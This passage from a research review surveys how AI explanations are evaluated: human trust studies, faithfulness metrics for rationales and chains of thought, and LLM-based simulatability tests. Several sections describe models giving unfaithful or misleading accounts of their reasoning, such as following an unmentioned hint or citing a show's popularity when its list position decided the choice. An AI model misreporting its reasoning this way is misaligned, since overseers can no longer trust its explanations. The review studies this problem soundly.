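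The plan-based format won the most votes for overall preference, with 26% against 22% for the plain chain of thought. But when the researchers planted an error in the text, people located it 57.1% of the time in the plan-based version and 95.5% of the time in the plain one. These percentages come from few answers, since each person saw each format only once in this part of the study. The planted errors also played no part in how GPT-5 reached its answer, so finding them tests proofreading more than understanding of the model.

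In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people judge if an answer is right. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation or none. DeepSeek-V3, a separate model, wrote the arguments for and against the answers.

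| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 64.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 72.4 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the full reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. That result doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument fits the conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of both. They recommend showing both sides, which produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but the drop was only seven points. With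 about 100 judgements behind each percentage, the margin of error on a difference between groups is roughly 13 points.

The ratings in the last column are harder to dismiss. People rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer and the full trace the least helpful, even though a different model wrote the argument after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

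## What do automatic faithfulness metrics measure?

Automatic metrics use experiments on the model instead of human readers. A program deletes or changes some text, reruns the model and records what happens to the output, and it can do this thousands of times with little effort. The scores are meant to show whether the explanation accurately describes how the model made its prediction. Since nobody reads the explanation, they can't directly show whether it would help a person.

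### Keeping and removing the rationale

The ERASER benchmark, which DeYoung and colleagues released in 2020, brought together seven datasets with human-marked rationales and introduced two metrics for extractive rationales. Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted label when it receives the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

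A faithful rationale should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low score means that the rationale is sufficient. Suppose an ordinary classifier labels the thirteen-word film review positive with a probability of 0.90. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Rationale | Probability of "positive" from the rationale alone | Probability of "positive" from the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
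|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fantastic", "memorable" | 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| "fantastic" | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| "thin" | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.82 | −0.07 |

"Fantastic" and "memorable" together do well on both metrics, and "thin" does badly on both. "Fantastic" is sufficient on its own but scores only 0.06 for comprehensiveness, because "memorable" still supports the prediction after "fantastic" is removed. That low score doesn't prove that the classifier didn't use "fantastic", since it may have used both words when either would have been enough.

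The probabilities also come from texts that nobody would write. Without its rationale, the review reads "The plot is thin, but the acting is and the ending". A classifier trained on whole reviews has never seen text like this, so the broken English could account for part of the drop from 0.90 to 0.20. But Feng and colleagues' question-answering model became more confident when its question was reduced to "did", so a meaningless fragment can also get an excellent sufficiency score.

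One remedy is to delete the words from the training texts as well, train a new model on what is left, and compare it with a model trained on randomly shortened texts. Both models have then seen shortened text in training, but the score describes the new model rather than the model that needed explaining.

A select-then-predict model has less trouble with fragments because its classifier is trained on them. However, its sufficiency score is uninformative, because the model predicts from the rationale, which makes p(x) and p(r) equal and sufficiency zero by construction. Zheng and colleagues' word-counting model would get a perfect sufficiency score for the rationale "The", which no reader could understand.

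Running "The" through the whole model again, including the selector, would probably expose that code, since the hidden classifier can't judge a review from one word. But the same check wouldn't expose the disguised version. Given only "fantastic" and "memorable", its hidden classifier would presumably predict "positive" again. Without those words, it would have only the complaint about the plot, so its prediction would presumably change. The rationale would pass both tests without explaining the selector's choice.

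### When language models pick out their own words

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, ran a removal test on four language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models labelled sentences from film reviews and looked for signs of forced labour in news articles. When a model answered correctly, the researchers asked it to extract the words that supported its answer. They then masked those words a few at a time and tracked the gap in probability between the correct answer and the alternative.

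Masking the words the models chose reduced this gap at least as much as masking the words human annotators chose, especially over the first tenth of the text. Yet the two sets of words could differ greatly. Agreement between models and annotators (Cohen's kappa) was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English film reviews, but only 0.12 to 0.17 for signs that an employer had abused a worker's vulnerability. Evidently, words that look wrong to a person can still affect the model's prediction.

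Low agreement can reflect disagreement among the human annotators rather than a fault in the model's rationale. On a third task, checking claims about climate change, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.24, but the annotators' agreement with each other averaged only 0.36.

Brandl and Eberle also report that the models' own rationales identified the most important words better than two attribution methods, which calculate a weight for every word. This comparison is unfair because the researchers sorted the words in each rationale by how much masking them reduced the score, whereas the order for the attribution methods came from the methods themselves. When the researchers masked the models' words in random order, the steep early drop in the score disappeared.

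The attribution methods also put a lot of weight on formatting, such as the marker that opens the text. A reader learns nothing from these weights, but they could be faithful because the model uses those markers in its calculations.

### Tests for written rationales

Sufficiency doesn't suit written rationales very well, because a sufficiency test would penalise them for leaving out what the reader already knows from the question. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, give the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The rationale, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", is meant to be read with the question. A model that receives only the rationale has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without knowing what the question was. On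 one set of commonsense questions, a model given only human-written rationales was 68.6% accurate, and one that also had the questions was 80.8% accurate.

Researchers have therefore devised other tests, each with its own sign of unfaithfulness.

| Test | What the researchers do | Sign of unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edit | Insert a word into the input | The answer changes, but the explanation doesn't mention the word |
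| Early answering | Cut the chain of thought short | The answer stays the same |
| Adding mistakes | Put an error into one step and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Filler tokens | Replace the chain of thought with dots | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the start of the chain and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| CC-SHAP | Calculate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation | The two patterns differ |
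| Noise | Disturb the numerical representation of the input | Only the answer or only the explanation breaks down |
| Feature importance | Remove the words that matter most for the answer and retrain, then do the same for the explanation | The other output suffers no more than after random removal |

Atanasova and colleagues (2023) introduced counterfactual edits, training a separate network to make the insertions. A version that needs less compute inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. Mayne and colleagues object that such insertions make the text less natural, which is also a problem with masking. They also describe a "vanishing signal problem" with tests that rely on tricking a model or catching errors in its reasoning. As models improve, they make fewer of these mistakes, so the tests have less to detect.

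The four ways of corrupting a chain of thought come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which applied them to a 175-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice tasks. Three of them test whether the model needed its written reasoning, which is related to faithfulness but isn't the same thing. A model may be able to answer an easy question without written reasoning, so replacing that reasoning with dots wouldn't change its answer, even if the reasoning was an accurate account. Another model may depend heavily on a chain of thought that leaves out the real reason for its answer.

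CC-SHAP, by Parcalabescu and Frank, uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a word to many combinations of the other words. It calculates one set of values for the answer and another for the explanation, then measures how similar they are on a scale from −1 to 1. It compares which words mattered, but not what the explanation claims about them. Two explanations could get the same score even if one depended on the word "thin" for the right reason and the other for the wrong reason.

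Wiegreffe and colleagues designed the last two tests for models that produce an answer and a rationale together. They fine-tuned T5 and added increasing amounts of random noise to its input. On the commonsense questions, the answers and rationales were both still robust at a noise variance of 15, and both had severely degraded at 20. Removing the words that mattered for the answer damaged the rationale more than removing random words did, and removing the words that mattered for the rationale likewise did more damage to the answer.

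T5 therefore passed, but the researchers describe these properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The noise test in particular is easy to pass. At a variance of 20, T5 answered the hamburger question with garbled text, and such strong noise would probably disrupt two unrelated mechanisms at about the same variance.

### Testing the metrics on edited models

To test whether a metric detects faithfulness, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) obtains such explanations by editing facts in language models.

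1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Make two edited copies of a model. In one, Rihanna is a researcher, and in the other, a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no", for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation to match each copy, one saying that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that Rihanna is a lawyer.
4. Score both explanations on the first copy. The "researcher" explanation is faithful to that copy and the "lawyer" explanation isn't, so the first should score higher.

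The share of pairs that a metric F ranks correctly is its diagnosticity:

D(F) = (1 ÷ |Z|) × Σ 1[F(faithful) > F(unfaithful)]

Here Z is the set of pairs, and 1[…] equals one when the inequality holds and zero otherwise. A metric with random scores would get 50%.

Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies about cities and countries, counting objects of a given type, and answering multi-step StrategyQA questions. In the main experiment, they made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, first for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B. The simulatability metric here uses another model in place of a human reader.

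| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Post-hoc explanations* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 55.4 / 54.0 | 34.5 / 89.8 | 55.1 / 46.6 | 47.5 / 56.0 |
| Simulatability | 1.3 / 7.7 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 0.5 / 2.0 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| *Chains of thought* | | | | |
| Early answering | 75.2 / 41.6 | 50.1 / 30.0 | 46.8 / 28.6 | 49.0 / 46.5 |
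| Filler tokens | 82.4 / 28.0 | 55.4 / 55.1 | 43.2 / 26.6 | 51.5 / 47.0 |
| Adding mistakes | 49.3 / 40.5 | 58.0 / 59.9 | 57.9 / 41.7 | 44.0 / 55.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 56.1 / 56.3 | 56.1 / 50.9 | 60.9 / 58.1 | 51.0 / 53.5 |
| CC-SHAP | 55.9 / 59.8 | 31.8 / 93.9 | 53.9 / 50.6 | 49.0 / 54.0 |

Only the paraphrasing metric scored above 50% in all eight tests, and just five of those scores were significantly better than chance. At its best, it still misranked about four pairs in ten. The filler-token metric ranked 82.4% of the fact-checking pairs correctly for Qwen but 28.0% for Gemma, so for Gemma it usually ranked the unfaithful explanation higher.

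The metrics in the rows near zero mostly fail to distinguish the two explanations in a pair, rather than ranking the wrong one higher. Their scores are coarse, so the two explanations usually tie, and the formula counts every tie as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava scored the filler-token test as a plain yes or no, its result for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 82.4% to 0.8%.

The highest score in the table, 93.9% for CC-SHAP on Gemma's analogies, is also doubtful, because some of the explanations labelled faithful in that task may not be. If an edit has worked, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It did so for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the analogy edits contradicted famous facts such as the capital of France.

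Scores also depend on how the model is edited. When Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, the filler-token score on fact-checking dropped from 82.4% to 45.9%, and no chain-of-thought metric reached 50% on that task. They report correlations of at least 0.90 between the two methods' results, but two metrics with scores near zero would be enough to produce a high correlation. With a prompt edit, the faithful explanation repeats something the prompt has just stated, and some metrics may just be responding to that match.

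On the multi-step questions, no metric did significantly better than chance. With only 200 pairs, a metric would have needed to score about 57% to reach significance. The four metrics tested on the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen did not improve consistently.

### Do the metrics agree with each other?

Metrics that measure the same property should give similar results. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) tested this on a model that answers questions about images and explains its answers in writing. It adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness to written explanations and compared them with Attribution-Similarity, which, like CC-SHAP, checks whether the same parts of the input drive the answer and the explanation. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were not necessarily correlated with Attribution-Similarity.

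Ambsdorf also removed inputs that let the model write an explanation without using the part of the model that had answered the question. This should have made the model more faithful. Attribution-Similarity rose as expected for the text in one dataset, but not for the images in that dataset or for either text or images in the other.

Faithfulness metrics disagree more sharply about chains of thought. A popular test adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains failed in every setting. They then ran two other tests on the chains that failed. In both, a chain passes if disrupting the reasoning changes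 the model's answer. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model and type of hint. The second test makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. At least half of the Llama-3.2-3B chains that could be tested this way passed.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of the explanations counted as failures are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't mention everything that influenced an answer. As evidence, they sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated how often at least one in a group mentioned the hint. With groups of 16, the rate reached nearly 90% for Gemma when the hint came from the professor. The rate hardly rose for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

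The distinction is useful, but the tests supporting it are lenient. A user normally sees only one chain of thought, so a more revealing one that the model might have written doesn't help them. The unlearning test passes a chain if any one of its steps matters, which gives longer chains more chances to pass. Whatever researchers call it, leaving out the decisive hint is a serious problem for someone trying to predict the model.

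Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, looked for a property the metrics share by training models to do well on one metric and measuring their scores on the others. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them, and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring chain. In some runs, they also trained it to avoid the lowest-scoring one. Training on one of the four corruption tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the metrics were unrelated, this would happen in about 36 of 72, so they overlap a little.

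Training on the unlearning test improved the other kinds of metric more reliably, doing so in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues recommend it as the better target. The gains were small, though. Training on even the best corruption test raised the share of reasoning steps that mattered under the unlearning test by only about four percentage points.

### Expert labels and hints as a yardstick

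Researchers can also check a metric against human judgement. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful, then tested eleven methods of detecting the unfaithful ones. One method, adding mistakes to the reasoning steps, beat random guessing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but its F1 score ranged from 66.7 on algebra to 15.4 on biology. The researchers explain that corrupting a step is informative only if the answer depends on that step, which is more common in mathematics.

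The best detectors overall were language models that read and judged the reasoning, one of which scored between 41.6 and 79.2. This would be expected if the labels measured how the reasoning looks. The experts had no access to the models' internal calculations and relied on visible signs such as skipped steps and contradictions. They agreed closely only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't settle. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to asking people about faithfulness also applies here, so the benchmark can't show that the judges detect anything more than implausible reasoning.

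Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithfulness without reference to a particular task. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they require three properties:

- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
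- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

A model that follows a hint without mentioning it fails on completeness, because the hint affects the answer without passing through the chain of thought.

They checked their metrics on two models that had changed their answers after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%, so Qwen3 should score as more faithful. It did on metrics based on entropy and on the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the text, but one measure of necessity ranked the two models in the opposite order. That measure blocks the answer's access to the chain of thought and calculates how far the answer probabilities move, much as comprehensiveness does with a rationale.

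This result is useful evidence against the blocking measure, but it only weakly supports the other measures, because a metric that ranked the two models at random would be right half the time. The ranking also depends on how often each model mentioned the hint, a criterion that Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

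## What happens when a language model replaces the human reader?

Many researchers now use a language model as the simulator because it can make thousands of predictions in an afternoon. But this simulator may already be better at the task than most people, and it can use clues in an explanation that no person would notice.

The simplest score is the simulatability gain, which Hase and Bansal had used with people. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues calculated it in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) for commonsense questions with five possible answers. They trained one copy of T5 to write rationales, another to answer from the question alone, and a third to answer from the question and a written rationale. The copy without rationales got 57.0% right and the copy with them got 43.9%, so the gain was −13.1 points.

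The model that wrote the rationales had been trained on poor examples. Sun and colleagues found that 88% of the human-written rationales in one part of the dataset added no background knowledge, and that the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" served as the rationale for 119 of 1,221 questions. But a model trained on a more carefully collected dataset did hardly better, with a gain of −12.4 points.

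These scores measure how well the rationales help T5 answer questions, not how well they reveal a model's behaviour, because the study had no target model and compared T5's answers with the dataset's correct ones.

### Separating leaks from reasons

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had already trained T5 to predict a target model's outputs instead of the correct answers. They also adjusted for label leakage, which is hard to avoid in written rationales. They estimated that human explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and 97% on e-SNLI's sentence pairs.

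Their simulator makes three predictions for each explanation: one from the input and the explanation together, one from the input alone, and one from the explanation alone. If the third prediction is correct, the explanation counts as leaking. For explanation i, let aᵢ be 1 if the simulator is right with both the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. Let bᵢ be the same for the input alone. Then

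LAS₀ = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over the non-leaking explanations

LAS₁ = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over the leaking explanations

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

An explanation that leaks the answer can still get a positive score. One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the model chose "exhaustion". Its explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. This scored +1 because it corrected a simulator that had guessed wrong from the question alone. A human-written explanation for another question consisted only of the words "being able to use", which repeated a wrong option. It scored −1 because it misled a simulator that had been right without it.

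Averaging the two groups separately keeps leaking explanations from outweighing the rest.

| Explanations | Number | Correct from the input alone | Correct with the explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 54 | 81 | +30 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 86 | +26 |

The simple gain is 26 points, even though the explanations that don't give away the answer do slight harm. LAS is the average of the gains for the two groups of explanations, ½ (30 − 10), or 10 points. A model that learned to restate its answer in every explanation could raise the simple gain a lot, but it could improve only one of the two terms in LAS.

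The adjustment can make the score depend too heavily on a few explanations. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3%, or 30 out of 1,000, determine half of the score. Lucky guesses also put some explanations in the wrong group. On a task with three labels, a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation will still guess the output correctly about a third of the time, and that explanation will then be counted as leaking.

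Hase and colleagues found that explanations written for a given answer scored higher than explanations written before the model had chosen one, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues later conjectured about chains of thought. Hase and colleagues' best method wrote an explanation for every possible answer, then used a classifier to choose between the answers. Its explanations scored close to human ones.

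### Questions with no right answer

Researchers can also avoid leakage by never showing the simulator an explanation of the item it has to predict, as Hase and Bansal did with people. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that does this with GPT-4 as the simulator. Its yes-or-no questions, such as moral dilemmas, have no objectively correct answer. If the questions were about calculus, a good calculus lesson would help GPT-4 predict any competent model's answers, even if the lesson contained nothing about that model.

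The questions come from scenario templates with five gaps, each filled with one of 15 phrases. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so GPT-4 can't succeed just by interpolating between familiar cases. For each test question, GPT-4's prompt included the ten most similar training questions, the target model's probability of answering "yes" to each, and an explanation of each answer. GPT-4 then predicted the probability for the test question.

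Mills and colleagues scored these predictions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, where zero is perfect. If the target model says "yes" with probability 0.8 and GPT-4 predicts 0.6, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Without explanations, the average was 0.10 for one target model and 0.08 for the other, Vicuna-7B. With four kinds of explanation, including written rationales, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.10, and no kind reliably helped. Vicuna's rationales seemed to make the predictions slightly worse on average, but most of that effect came from one of the twelve topics, where the divergence rose from 0.12 to 0.27.

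To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, the researchers had it predict an artificial model that added up a weighted score for the five gaps. A vague description of the weights reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. So GPT-4 could use a good explanation, at least of a very simple model. The language models' rationales may just have been poor, since the two models that wrote them in 2023 had only 3 and 7 billion parameters.

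### A positive result with newer models

Mayne and colleagues got a much better result in 2026 with 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records from seven public datasets, one of them made up of moral dilemmas, into short descriptions. Each target model answered a yes-or-no question about a description, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave, and explained its answer. A simulator then predicted the target model's answer for another record that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it.

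Using real records avoids two weaknesses of invented follow-ups. Random edits can produce nonsense, such as a medically impossible patient, and follow-ups too far from the original question can depend on information the explanation doesn't give. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader who understands the explanation can still mispredict the model's answer, because the explanation doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

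The study's measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a simulator's accuracy from 70% to 79%, NSG is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 30%, because it closes the same share of the smaller gap to 100%. A given change in accuracy therefore moves NSG more when the baseline is high. A three-point fall gives −30% from a baseline of 90%, but only −10% from a baseline of 70%.

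Across 7,000 pairs of records and five simulators, every target model's explanations helped on average. Accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. This held for both chains of thought and explanations written for the user. The gains varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On particular datasets, some models' explanations had no detectable benefit or were harmful.

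No explanation could have scored 100%, because the target models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible score for two models by sampling their answers repeatedly. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9%. Inconsistent answers therefore account for only part of the gap between these scores and 100%.

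Between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. The rate was highest for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, at 15.1%, but was still 7.7% for GPT-5.2, including its explanation for letting the vehicle continue straight. On the income task, misleading explanations were associated with changes to education and occupation in a record, but not with changes to sex, race or age. This looks more like difficulty describing how the model weighs relevant facts than an attempt to hide a bias.

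All five simulators were language models, and none was among the strongest available. Hong and Roth's January study tested both people and language models, and the language models gained much more from explanations. Explanations from a model with an NSG of 36.5% may therefore help people much less.

### Do models know something about themselves?

An explanation might help a simulator only because it contains sensible reasoning about heart disease, regardless of which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping each explanation for one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. The table gives the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

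| Family | Own explanation (%) | Another family's explanation (%) | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were better in all five families, and none of the confidence intervals includes zero. The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage could come from a private chain of thought that the model can use when it explains its answer, but the Gemma models don't have one and still showed a small advantage.

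In the table, borrowed explanations delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge. The remaining advantage is also small when measured as accuracy. If a simulator is right 70% of the time without explanations, three points of NSG amount to 0.9 percentage points, or about one extra correct prediction in 110.

The remaining advantage is evidence that explanations carry some information about the particular model that wrote them. This advantage could arise without a model observing its own calculations. A model that has learned to associate a certain type of chest pain with heart disease will probably rely on that association when it answers and mention it when asked for reasons, because the same training shaped both. Another model might stress age instead. Each model's explanation would then indicate which associations it relies on.

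### Behaviour that nobody planned

The patient records have a handful of named features, and a useful explanation only has to indicate which ones matter and in which direction. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour whose cause could be almost anything in a prompt. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for surprising responses. An AI agent then edited the prompts to find out what had caused these responses.

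In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", this happened in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

For each test item, the simulator judges whether an edit like this one would change the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it shifted the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15. The agent had also considered the edits that made no difference worth testing, so a simulator can't reject them just because they look silly.

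Karvonen and colleagues gave five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, the full conversation, either alone or with the target model's explanation of its behaviour. The target models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. Without special training, neither model produced explanations that helped any of the simulators.

The researchers suggest that different tasks may explain the conflict with Mayne and colleagues' result, which seems likely. Model size probably isn't the reason, since even Qwen3-0.6B's explanations helped with the patient records. Two changed features in a record are easy to compare with a stated rule, but an explanation of a long conversation may never mention the phrase that the test edits. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was unexpected. A model that makes a mistake about a function presumably doesn't know that the parameter names misled it,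 so it can't report them as the cause.

The reason a model gives for its choice can be sensible but wrong. When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

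The simulators may also have had little room to improve. The strongest ones already predicted well from the conversation, and some edits may have effects that no one can predict without trying them. Three tools that read a model's internal activations didn't help either. The null result is therefore weaker evidence that the explanations were uninformative than if another kind of explanation had helped.

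### Rationales and highlighted evidence

Researchers usually test extractive and written explanations separately. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the two by turning highlights into sentences. They used Wikipedia passages, each with several questions, some of which the passage didn't answer. A target model answered one question, and GPT-5-mini predicted the target model's answer to another question about the same passage.

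For the highlights, an attribution method removed parts of the passage to see which ones affected the answer. A template then presented the result with the words "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, a language model rewrote the evidence more fluently. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
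|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Evidence rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A plain list of evidence can therefore be more useful to a machine simulator than a rationale the model writes after answering. Single words didn't help the simulator, just as they didn't help many of the people in earlier experiments. The result for rewritten evidence is odd because the rewriter and the templates used the same evidence. The rewriter may have dropped important details, or GPT-5-mini may benefit from seeing a sentence repeated word for word, which would be a quirk of the simulator.

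Much of the large gain from chains of thought is also not specific to the model that produced them. When Hong and Roth used Llama's chains of thought to predict the other two models, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain for Llama itself. One of their examples suggests why. The follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought pointed out that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Any model that reads the passage carefully should reach the same conclusion, so the chain of thought helps predict other models too. Mayne and colleagues' swap test showed the same pattern, with a smaller advantage for the model's own explanation.

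### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A simulator can also do well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in ConSim, a test that some of the same researchers introduced in 2025. In ConSim, a language model receives a classifier's predictions on example texts, with or without explanations, then predicts the classifier's output on new texts. The test items are split evenly between texts the classifier got right and texts it got wrong.

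The researchers included a condition in which the simulator received only a description of the task and the names of the classes. It had no examples of the classifier's behaviour and no explanations, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Suppose a simulator matches a share c of the classifier's correct outputs and a share e of its errors. Because the test is balanced,

score = ½c + ½e

A score of 0.7 requires c + e = 1.4. Since c can't exceed 1, e must be at least 0.4, so the simulator matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier.

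A simulator and a classifier trained on similar text may well make many of the same mistakes. On a task with two labels, a simulator that misreads a sarcastic review will match a classifier that also misreads it. On a balanced test, a reader who ignores the classifier will score 50% only if the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, so the test still needs a baseline without explanations.

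Explanations made little difference over that baseline. Three of the four simulators improved slightly with them, while Llama-3.1-8B did worse. Poché and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession. One method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", which made the classifier less likely to predict that class. Another used "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Both methods scored 0.712 on a set of three medical professions. Gains were clearest on a difficult dataset of emotions with easily confused labels, where the simulator could rely less on its own judgement.

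To prevent this, one version of ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator can't solve the task directly. But an explanation can reveal what the classes are. The researchers tested a deliberately empty method that "explains" each prediction by naming the class. If the classifier outputs Class_0 for a surgeon's biography, the explanation is "surgeon". This method contains nothing about how the classifier works, but it outscored every real one because hiding the names had turned the test into working out which profession each label stood for.

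Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier didn't solve the problem either, and it generally lowered the simulator's score. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the target model's errors and adding a baseline that only leaks the label. They also recommend using several simulators, preferably strong ones, and reporting each one's results separately, with enough repetitions to show the size and significance of any effect. The tasks should be new or difficult enough that the simulator can't solve them from its training alone. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones might make more use of the explanations.

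Mayne and colleagues' study meets some of these recommendations. It used five simulators and subtracted a baseline to remove what a simulator could predict without the explanation. But its datasets are old and well known, and subtracting the baseline doesn't remove the effect of an explanation that makes the simulator better at the task itself. The success of borrowed explanations suggests that this effect accounts for part of the gain.

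### Training models to be predictable

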